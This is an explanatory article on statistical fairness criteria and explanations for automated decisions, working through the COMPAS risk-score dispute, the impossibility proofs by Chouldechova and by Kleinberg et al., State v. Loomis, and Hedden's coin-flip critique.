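# Statistical fairness criteria and the demand for understandable explanations in automated decisions

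## Statistical criteria of fairness and kinds of explanation

Algorithmic fairness is the question of when a decision based on a computer model treats people fairly. Banks use such models to decide on loans, courts consult them about bail, and public authorities have used them to award grades and check benefit claims. To build most of these models, a developer supplies records of many past cases, and a learning program finds which features were associated with an outcome, such as a loan default or a new arrest. The resulting model then predicts that outcome for a new person, called the decision subject.

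People judge automated decisions in two ways. Computer scientists mostly compare groups, for example by checking whether a model makes mistakes about women as often as about men. Lawyers, psychologists and many of the people affected ask whether the person a decision is about can find out the reasons for it.

### A hundred loans

A statistical fairness criterion is a requirement that some measured quantity, such as an error rate, be equal across groups. One small table is enough to define most of the common ones. Suppose that a bank has a model predict, for each of 100 applicants, whether they will default. The bank then lends to all of them anyway, as an experiment, and waits. (In ordinary business a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so real tables of this sort are harder to fill in.) Statisticians call the result a confusion matrix:

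| | Model predicts repayment | Model predicts default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repaid** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Defaulted** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| **Total** | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome in question, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, here 8 of the 80 who repaid, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, here 4 of the 20 who defaulted, or 20%. If the bank had acted on the predictions, it would have turned away 8 customers who would have repaid and lent to 4 who would have defaulted.

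Even good reference works can use the wrong denominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone flagged, which here would give 8 of 24, or a third. That is the false discovery rate. The meaning of "positive" also varies. In the table, a positive prediction is bad news, as it is with scores for the risk of reoffending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, count repayment as the positive outcome, which reverses the names of the two errors. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness and machine learning textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, mentions this inversion as a frequent source of confusion.

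### What each criterion equalizes

Suppose those hundred applicants are the women who applied to the bank, and a second table covers the men. $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model predicts default, $Y=1$ means that the applicant does default, and $A$ is the applicant's group. Then $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ is the share of group $a$ that the model flags.

Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of every group. The model flags 24% of the women, so it must flag 24% of the men. This addresses the complaint that the bank turns away a larger share of one group than of another, but it ignores who repays. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, object that a bank could choose carefully among the women and carelessly among the men and still pass. They also object that where base rates differ between groups, even a model that never made a mistake would fail.

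Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In symbols, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$ must be the same for every group, both for $y=0$ and for $y=1$. Men who would repay must run the same 10% risk of a wrong flag, and the model must miss 20% of the men who default. The criterion responds to the complaint that reliable borrowers from one group are wrongly refused more often than reliable borrowers from another, while the model approves more of the other group's bad risks. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this requirement error rate balance. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In the table above, this means only that the false positive rates must be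 equal.

Predictive parity requires that, among the people the model flags, the same share of each group turn out to have the outcome, so $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a)$ must not vary with the group. Of the 24 women flagged, 16 defaulted, so two thirds of the flagged men must default as well. This criterion addresses the complaint that the bank refuses members of one group on weaker evidence. Equalized odds is calculated along the rows of the table and predictive parity down a column. A proof that came out of the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, shows that when base rates differ, no model that makes errors can satisfy both criteria.

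Many models produce a probability, and the bank then chooses the threshold above which it refuses a loan. Calibration within groups is a criterion for such models. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan define it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) as the requirement that the fraction of people with the outcome match the score, at every score and in every group. Among women with a score of 30%, for example, 30% default, and the same is true of men. The criterion addresses the complaint that the same score means different things depending on who has it. Chouldechova uses a slightly looser definition, which requires the default rate at each score to be the same for both groups but not to equal the score. The difference matters little, since *Classification* briefly proves that relabelling the scores turns the looser property into the stricter one.

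Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a calibrated score can violate predictive parity once the bank applies a threshold. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with a score above 50%. Ten women are above the threshold, all with scores of 60%, and ten men, all with scores of 90%. Six of the women and nine of the men would default, as the scores predicted, so 60% of the refusals are correct for women and 90% for men. A calibrated score is also easy to misread as a fact about one applicant. If a hundred people have a score of 30% and thirty of them default, the score does not show in advance which thirty it will be.

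Hardt and colleagues call these criteria "oblivious". For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, each group has a four-cell table of predictions and actual outcomes, and whether statistical parity, equalized odds or predictive parity holds depends only on those eight numbers. It doesn't depend on which features the model used, how it combined them or what the bank intended. An outsider can therefore test a secret model from its results alone, but the criteria can't distinguish a sensible rule from an absurd one if both produce the same eight numbers.

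### Kinds of explanation

Explanations are meant to provide some of what statistical criteria omit, and what makes a good explanation depends on who is asking. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett and colleagues suggest asking to whom a system is interpretable rather than whether it is interpretable. The people who may need an explanation include the decision subject, the official who has to act on the model's output and answer for it, and the auditor who checks the system from outside on behalf of a regulator, a court or the public.

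An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. One example is a short scorecard that adds points for years in the same job and subtracts points for each missed payment, with no loan below a fixed total. An official can work out the score by hand and notice when a case does not fit. An auditor can use the scorecard to see what the bank would do with any applicant. A model's size matters as much as its type. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) point out in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that even a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, stops being readable when it has too many branches.

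When a model is too complicated to read, the bank can offer only a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers this a mistake whenever the stakes are high, because explaining opaque models will tend to keep bad practices going. She argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model, and an applicant who reads it cannot tell whether it does. A bank that uses a scorecard can also give customers a short account of a single decision, but anyone can check that account against the scorecard.

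The most familiar short explanation is a list of the factors that counted most. In the version that Binns and colleagues call "input influence", each input has a number showing how strongly and in which direction it affected the decision, such as minus 7 for existing debts and plus 4 for a steady income. Developers have used such lists to see which features a model relies on, and a list may also help an official decide whether to overrule the model. Decision subjects receive something similar in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give a statement of reasons to people they turn down. However, an applicant cannot learn from the list how much lower their debts would have to be to be approved.

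A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The general form is that the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had the values they had, and would have returned $p'$ if those variables had had other values and everything else had been the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but the smallest change doesn't help if it involves something the applicant cannot alter, and several different counterfactuals may be more useful than one.

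This kind of explanation is mainly for the decision subject. Wachter and colleagues want it to help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and they stress that none of these aims requires disclosing the model's internal logic. The form comes from philosophical work on knowledge, where a reason for a belief can be something without which the person would not have held it. Such a reason need not be a good one. If someone trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, "had he been a Leo, I would not have trusted him" is an accurate explanation. Similarly, the £45,000 figure describes how the model decides, and does not show that a person with that income is more likely to repay.

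Another kind of explanation compares the person with a similar earlier case. In a fictional example from Binns and colleagues, an insurer's computer refuses its cheapest premium to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver. The insurer tells her about Claire, an earlier customer aged 38 with similar mileage and habits, who had an accident within the following year. Sarah can object that Claire is not like her, and an official can check whether the two are really similar, but neither learns how much weight the similarity had in the decision. The same materials include a "demographic" explanation, which instead gives statistics on how people of the same age, sex, income or occupation as Sarah fared.

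An account of the whole procedure describes what data the developers used, what outcome the model predicts, how accurate audits have found it, and who reviews the results. Auditors and regulators need this most, because they have to judge whether a system is lawful for everyone it affects. An applicant may get little from it, since it leaves out the factors that decided her case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether fairness calls for explaining which factors weighed most, advising on what to change, or both.

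### Distributive, procedural and informational fairness

Researchers who study how people react to explanations took much of their vocabulary from organisational psychology, which had long examined how people judge decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal. That field studies perceived fairness, which is how fair people judge a decision or system to be, regardless of any statistical measure. Perceived fairness is more than satisfaction with the result. Binns and colleagues cite early work showing that people can think a decision just even when it goes against them.

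Psychologists usually use the word "justice" for the parts of this judgement. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) trace these parts to a handful of sources. They trace distributive fairness, which concerns the result, to Morton Deutsch's 1975 article on equity, equality and need as rival rules for sharing things out. They trace procedural fairness, the perceived fairness of how the decision-maker reached the result, to a 1980 chapter by Gerald Leventhal. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag added the treatment of the person in 1986, which included both respect and adequate explanation. Jason Colquitt, who published a widely used measure in 2001, treats explanation separately as informational fairness, the perceived adequacy and honesty of the explanation for a decision. A woman whose loan application is rejected might think that her income entitled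 her to the loan, that the bank should not have considered her postcode, and that its letter was boilerplate. These are separate complaints about the result, the procedure and the explanation.

In research on human decision-makers, these judgements are distinct but tend to be correlated. A thorough explanation helps people assess the procedure, and people who find the procedure fair are more inclined to accept the result. Binns and colleagues see this as a rationale for legal rights to information about automated decisions, such as those in European data protection law. They also warn that an explanation could make a system seem fairer by playing on people's biases, without changing how the system treats anyone.

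### Groups and single persons

Statistical criteria describe groups, while an explanation of a decision addresses one person. This difference fits an older philosophical distinction. Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separated cases in which what a person is due depends on how others fare from cases in which it does not. A complaint that a bank refuses more sound borrowers in one group than in another is comparative, but an applicant could complain that the bank never explained its decision even if she were the only applicant it ever had. The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also covers the two in separate chapters, one on an individual's objections to a decision scheme and another, *Relative notions of fairness*, on uneven treatment of groups.

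Either demand can be met without the other. Suppose the bank drops its model and refuses 24% of applicants by lot. Men and women then face the same refusal and error rates, so statistical parity and equalized odds both hold. But no applicant can learn anything about her own case, because nothing about it affected the decision. The method that Hardt and colleagues give for adjusting a score to satisfy equalized odds can also involve chance, since it sets a different threshold for each group and sometimes makes that threshold partly random. Conversely, a bank might refuse everyone who has moved house in the past year. Every applicant can understand that rule, check it and plan around it, but the false positive rates will differ if men who repay their loans move more often than women who repay theirs.

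Lindermayr and colleagues expect the gap to appear in practice, in systems that pass a formal test but still seem unjust to the people they affect. Their framework is at an early stage and rests on existing theory; interviews and experiments are planned. It is still unclear which of the two demands people are making when they call an automated decision unfair, and whether an institution that has met one can expect to be seen as meeting the other.

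## The COMPAS risk score and the proof that fairness criteria conflict

In 2016 the computer program COMPAS drew complaints about both unfairness and lack of explanation. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and courts and prison services in several American states use it. In May the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program's mistakes disadvantaged Black defendants more than white ones. In July the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man who objected that nobody would tell him how the program had scored him. Within a year, the argument over ProPublica's report led to proofs that several statistical fairness criteria cannot all be met at once.

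### ProPublica's error rates

The company Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, developed COMPAS. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores come from 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and the rest filled in by officials from criminal records. The program labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

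ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters tested the program. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth against the county's criminal records to see who had been arrested again within two years. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. (In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.) For the error rates they used the 7,214 people with a full two years of records, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The counts for the two largest groups were these:

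| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrested again within two years (base rate)** | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| **Scored medium or high, among those not arrested again (false positive rate)** | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| **Scored low, among those arrested again (false negative rate)** | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| **Arrested again, among those scored medium or high** | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

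Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. COMPAS therefore falls far short of equalized odds, and the differences in both error rates disadvantage Black defendants.

ProPublica also tested whether other factors the program uses explained the difference. After it adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes, the current charge and whether the person went on to reoffend, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Chouldechova ran a similar check on the people who were not arrested again. Among them, the odds of a false alarm were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the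 seriousness of the charge.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe based its defence on the last row of the table. COMPAS's medium and high scores were correct about equally often for both groups, so it came close to predictive parity. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that the reporters chose statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates, and so wrongly found bias.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers who had no wish to defend COMPAS as a product, reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data to see whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups, which is the usual test for bias in educational and psychological testing. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of those who were white and 35% of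 those who were Black were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high ones. Adding race to a person's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the predictions. The score was therefore roughly calibrated in the looser sense, although the six-point gap at the low end is not negligible.

Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's grouping of medium scores with high ones. The grouping affects the error rates but doesn't explain the disparity. When they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the ratio between them grew. The false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%, respectively. Their stronger objection was that Northpointe had developed the scores for people already convicted and under supervision. However, Broward County was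 using them on people awaiting trial, and ProPublica had set out to test that use.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* argues that a comparison between races has to correct for age, sex and earlier crimes, and that Black defendants get higher scores than similar white defendants. This is compatible with what Flores and colleagues found. The COMPAS questionnaire also covers other characteristics, including education and employment. If those answers help to predict arrests and differ between the groups, Black defendants will score higher than white defendants of the same age and record, and the scores can still be calibrated. Error rates cannot settle whether it is fair to count such characteristics against a defendant.

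The two sides could accept each other's arithmetic and still disagree because they were using different criteria. ProPublica had itself published the 63% and 59%, and the tables in the reply by Flores and colleagues show false positive rates of 42% and 22%, close to ProPublica's own. It was not yet widely understood that COMPAS could not have met both criteria.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed why with one equation. Let $p$ be the base rate in a group, here the share of its members who are arrested again. Let PPV, for positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who are arrested again, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then in every group

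$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

The equation follows from counting the correct and wrong flags. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the model flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them, which makes $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ correct flags. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong flags for every correct one. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are four wrong flags for every six correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

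Suppose a model has the same PPV of 0.6 and the same false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 600 people each, but half of the first group reoffends and only 40% of the second. The first group has 300 reoffenders, and the model flags 210 of them. Since 60% of flags are correct, it must flag 350 people in total, so 140 of the flags are wrong. The other 300 people do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 140 out of 300, or about 47%. The second group has 240 reoffenders, and the model flags 168 of them, out of 280 flags in total. The other 112 flags fall on the 360 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 31%.

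In this example, the model misses the same share of re-offenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But the first group has more re-offenders, so the model flags more people in it. The same share of flags is wrong in both groups, so the first group has more wrong flags among fewer people who do not re-offend, which gives it a higher false positive rate. To equalize the false positive rates, a developer has to let either the PPV or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

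When base rates differ, PPV and both error rates can be equal across groups only if the model never flags anyone wrongly. PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the false negative rates can be equal too. Such a model need not be perfect, since it may still miss many re-offenders. This exception is of no practical help for a risk score like COMPAS, where about four in ten flags are wrong.

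Chouldechova explains that a developer who insists on equal PPV can equalize either the false positive rates or the false negative rates and let the other differ. In the Broward data, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level while keeping PPV equal would have meant that COMPAS missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. Alternatively, the developer can give up equal PPV and equalize both error rates, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, because allowing even a small difference in PPV makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

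Her reason is that unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties when the penalty depends on the score. A rule might give everyone above the threshold the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences would then equal the difference between the longest and shortest sentence, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the choice is between prison and no prison, a Black defendant who would not have reoffended is almost twice as likely to go to prison as a white one, on ProPublica's figures. The calculation assumes that judges follow the score mechanically. Where a high score brings help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the group with the higher false positive rate benefits instead.

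The equation also shows how much a flaw in ProPublica's data matters. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year dataset contains too many re-offenders, which puts the overall rate of reoffending at 45.1%. A simple correction lowers it to 36.2%. The false positive rate is a share of the people who did not reoffend, so the extra re-offenders hardly affect it, and the false negative rate barely changes either. But the PPV depends on the base rate. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica measured them, the equation implies that only about 52% of flags were correct, rather than 61%. The error rates therefore remain unequal after the correction, but the program's flags were less reliable than the original tables suggest. The base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high as well, though the fairness criteria still conflict as long as the two rates differ.

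Another weakness is that the base rates count arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from the other, some of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% comes from policing, and some of the people counted as false positives did reoffend. The equation holds for whatever outcome the records contain, so we cannot use it to judge whether the records are fair.

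### The proof for probability scores

Chouldechova's result concerns a model that either flags a person or doesn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their conditions are calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions, which correspond to equal error rates. The balance conditions require that people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and that the same hold for people who do have it. ProPublica in effect complained that COMPAS violated the balance conditions, and the reply was that it satisfied calibration.

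The proof uses only averages. Calibration requires that 30 of every 100 group members with a score of 30% have the outcome. A hundred scores of 0.3 also add up to 30, so the sum of these members' scores equals the number who have the outcome. The same is true at every other score, and so for the whole group. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that its average score must equal its base rate $p$.

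The average can also be worked out in another way. Let $x$ be the average score of the members without the outcome, who make up a share $1-p$ of the group, and $y$ the average score of those with it, who make up a share $p$. The average over everyone is then $(1-p)x + py$, and calibration gives

$$(1-p)x + py = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

The balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. But $p/(1-p)$ is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so unless $1-y$ is zero, the formula gives that group a larger $x$, which violates the balance conditions. Therefore $y=1$ and $x=0$. Since every score is between 0 and 1, these averages are possible only if everyone with the outcome scored exactly 1 and everyone without it scored exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

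Suppose two groups have reoffending rates of 50% and 40%, and people who reoffend score 70% on average in both. If the scores are calibrated, people who don't reoffend must average 30% in the first group and 20% in the second. The people who don't reoffend did nothing to cause this gap, and better questions can't remove it unless they also eliminate the prediction errors.

The theorem has exactly two exceptions. One is perfect prediction, which requires that among people with the same record either all reoffend or none do. This does not happen with human behaviour over two years. The other is equal base rates. Both groups then have the same equation, and many pairs of $x$ and $y$ satisfy it. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions but is of no use to a court. More informative scores may also meet them. However, equal base rates do not guarantee that a score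 will meet all three. A calibrated score that separates risky from safe people better in one group than in the other will still violate the balance conditions.

The result holds regardless of how the scores are computed or whether they use race, and it applies equally to a judge who estimates risks without a computer. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not avoid the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if all three nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Calibrated scores also cannot satisfy the score version of statistical parity, which requires the same average score in each group, because each group's average must match its base rate and the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition to give up. The theorem also does not show that violating any of the conditions is unjust, and the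 philosopher Brian Hedden has used an example about coin flips to question whether it is.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

A court that cannot satisfy every criterion might keep calibration and require equality in only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examined this compromise in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They treat the average score of people without the outcome, $x$ above, as a generalized false positive rate, and $1-y$ as a generalized false negative rate. When these two rates are plotted against each other, every calibrated score for a group falls on a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates meet only where both error rates are zero. Calibrated scores can give the two groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate, or the same weighted sum of the two, but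 only one of these at a time unless prediction is perfect.

If the scores are already as accurate as the data allow, the developer can equalize even one error rate only by making the scores worse for the group with the lower rate. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking some members of that group at random, ignoring everything known about them, and assigning them the group's base rate of reoffending. The scores remain calibrated because people chosen at random reoffend at the base rate on average.

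In the example with base rates of 50% and 40%, people who did not reoffend had an average score of 30% in the first group and 20% in the second. To raise the 20% to 30%, the court would have to replace half the scores in the second group with a flat 40%. Half of that group would then have scores unrelated to their own records. The average score of the group's re-offenders would also fall from 70% to 55%, while it stayed at 70% in the first group, so equalizing one kind of error would open a 15-point gap in the other.

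Pleiss and colleagues prove that, given the scores they start from, no calibrated method can achieve the equality with fewer errors than theirs. They do not recommend their method where the stakes are high, since most practitioners would object to deciding part of a person's case by a coin toss. The random choice also leaves the person affected without an explanation, as when a bank refuses loans by lot.

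The drawbacks of this compromise depend on the data. When the researchers predicted incomes, they could equalize the false negative rates for women and men, but the gap in false positive rates grew. When they used heart disease records, they could equalize a weighted sum of errors between middle-aged and older patients with almost no drawbacks, because the two groups were nearly equal to begin with. The compromise failed with COMPAS. Black defendants who did not reoffend had such high scores on average that matching them would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving every white defendant the group's base rate, and no calibrated score can be that bad. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the useful remedy in such a case is to improve predictions for the group with more errors by collecting more data or finding more informative features.

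### Nearly equal rates

Both impossibility proofs assume exact equality, which few people would demand in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) examined what happens if a court or a school accepts differences of a few percentage points in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the PPV. For many pairs of base rates, they counted the combinations of these rates, in steps of one percentage point, that satisfy Chouldechova's equation. They found 3,640 combinations with no margin, all of them with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a margin of ten points. With a margin of five points, they found many combinations where the base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20. Combinations were most common when both base rates were close to 50%.

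In the example of two groups of 600 people, equal PPV and equal false negative rates produced false positive rates of 47% and 31%. If instead 62.5% of the flags are correct in the first group and 57.5% in the second, and the model misses 32.5% of the re-offenders in the first and 27.5% in the second, the equation gives false positive rates of 40.5% and 35.7%. No gap is then larger than five points. On paper, a base-rate difference much like the one in Broward County does not force the gaps of 20 points or more that ProPublica found in both error rates. But the model in this example has higher false positive and false negative rates for the first group, so near-equality would mean accepting worse predictions for the group with the higher base rate, which in Broward County is Black defendants.

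Bell and colleagues then used real records: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, grades at two Portuguese schools, loans in Taiwan, diabetes symptoms in Bangladesh, and American census data on subjects such as employment and travel to work. They drew 16 prediction tasks from these records and grouped people by sex, race, place of residence or education, which produced 32 cases. For each case, they used a solver to look for a set of people to flag, of whom 70% really had the outcome, such that all three rates were nearly equal across groups. The solver found such a set for at least one set size in 29 of the 32 cases.

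This result is less encouraging than it sounds. Many of the base rates were already close together, such as the loan default rates for men and women, which differed by 3.3 percentage points. A wider gap could restrict how many people the model could flag. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, and a solution existed only if the model flagged between 5% and 10% of the patients. Most importantly, the solver was given the actual outcomes when it chose whom to flag, whereas a bank or a court has to decide before the outcome is known, using features that predict it imperfectly. The experiment shows that a nearly fair list of people exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that would find it.

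Their result is consistent with that of Kleinberg and colleagues, who had proved that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction but had not worked out how near. When base rates differ moderately, this requirement can be fairly loose. A developer therefore can't justify large gaps by citing the theorems, because a conflict between the criteria doesn't show that the gaps in a particular system are as small as the data permit.

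### State v. Loomis

ProPublica could calculate error rates without knowing how COMPAS worked because it had the scores and the arrest records. But a defendant who wants to challenge his score needs to know what produced it. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but kept the calculations secret as proprietary information.

Eric Loomis encountered this secrecy when he was sentenced in Wisconsin. Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him a high risk for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violence. The report also included a caution against using the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison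 or how harsh a sentence should be.

The judge nevertheless mentioned the score when he ruled out probation. He cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested "that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received two consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information but could not check the score's accuracy because the method was secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS compares a person with a group, and that the program treated men and women differently. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that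 the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge replied that he had used the score only to corroborate his findings and would have passed the same sentence without it.

Loomis's argument about secrecy relied on earlier cases in which courts had sentenced defendants using reports they were not allowed to see. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court found that a death sentence based partly on such a report violated due process. The Wisconsin court thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge. It included his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could correct a wrong answer and use other evidence to argue that the scores were mistaken.

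That answer addresses only part of his complaint. The court accepted that the scores do not explain how COMPAS uses the information, and that Northpointe does not disclose the weights or the method of calculation. Loomis could confirm that 12 arrests was the right number, but he could not find out how much those arrests had added to his score, or whether fewer of them would have moved him from high risk to medium. He had neither a list of influential factors with their weights nor a counterfactual explanation, and without one of these it is hard to dispute the calculation itself rather than its inputs.

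The court answered the argument about individual sentences by limiting how judges may use the score. Using it as the determining factor would have raised a due process problem, because the score describes how people with similar histories have behaved, not what Loomis would do. The court found no violation because the judge had other, independent reasons for the sentence. A judge may therefore consult the score but must be able to justify the sentence without it.

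The court therefore upheld the sentence and allowed judges to go on using COMPAS within limits. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment must also warn the judge of four things:

- the company has invoked its property rights to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
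- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

The court based its warning about minority offenders partly on ProPublica's analysis, which had appeared less than two months earlier. It noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis and said it was in no position to judge the science. Both complaints about COMPAS therefore ended up in the same list of cautions for judges. A judge who reads the list learns that the weights are secret and that the errors may be unequal, but not what the weights are or how to correct a particular score.

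The decision was unanimous, with two concurring opinions. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the program's developer said he did not design it for sentencing. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article on the case, argues that the court failed to protect the defendant's right to due process.

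## Hedden's coin-flip example and whether the criteria measure fairness

The impossibility proofs create a moral dilemma only if the conflicting criteria are all requirements of fairness. If fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, any predictor that makes mistakes is unfair to someone whenever base rates differ. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair but violates nearly all of them.

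### Two rooms of coins

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. Everyone will flip their coin once, and a predictor has to forecast the results. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5, regardless of the room. No other method can be expected to do better, because nothing except the label helps to forecast the flip.

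Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, he supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Heads counts as the positive outcome:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Got heads (base rate)** | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
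| **Predicted heads** | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| **Predicted heads, among those who got tails (false positive rate)** | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| **Predicted tails, among those who got heads (false negative rate)** | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| **Got heads, among those predicted heads** | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| **Average score of those who got heads** | 0.69 | 0.52 |
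| **Average score of those who got tails** | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates statistical parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and both balance conditions. It fails ten of the eleven criteria Hedden checks. It satisfies only calibration within groups, since 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the other scores also match the share of people who get heads.

The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even, so their flips are harder to forecast. If a woman in room B took her coin to room A, her score would stay the same, and so would her chance of a wrong prediction. She therefore seems to have no grounds for complaint about her room. The base rates are also equal, so the example covers a case that the impossibility proofs do not, since they apply only when base rates differ.

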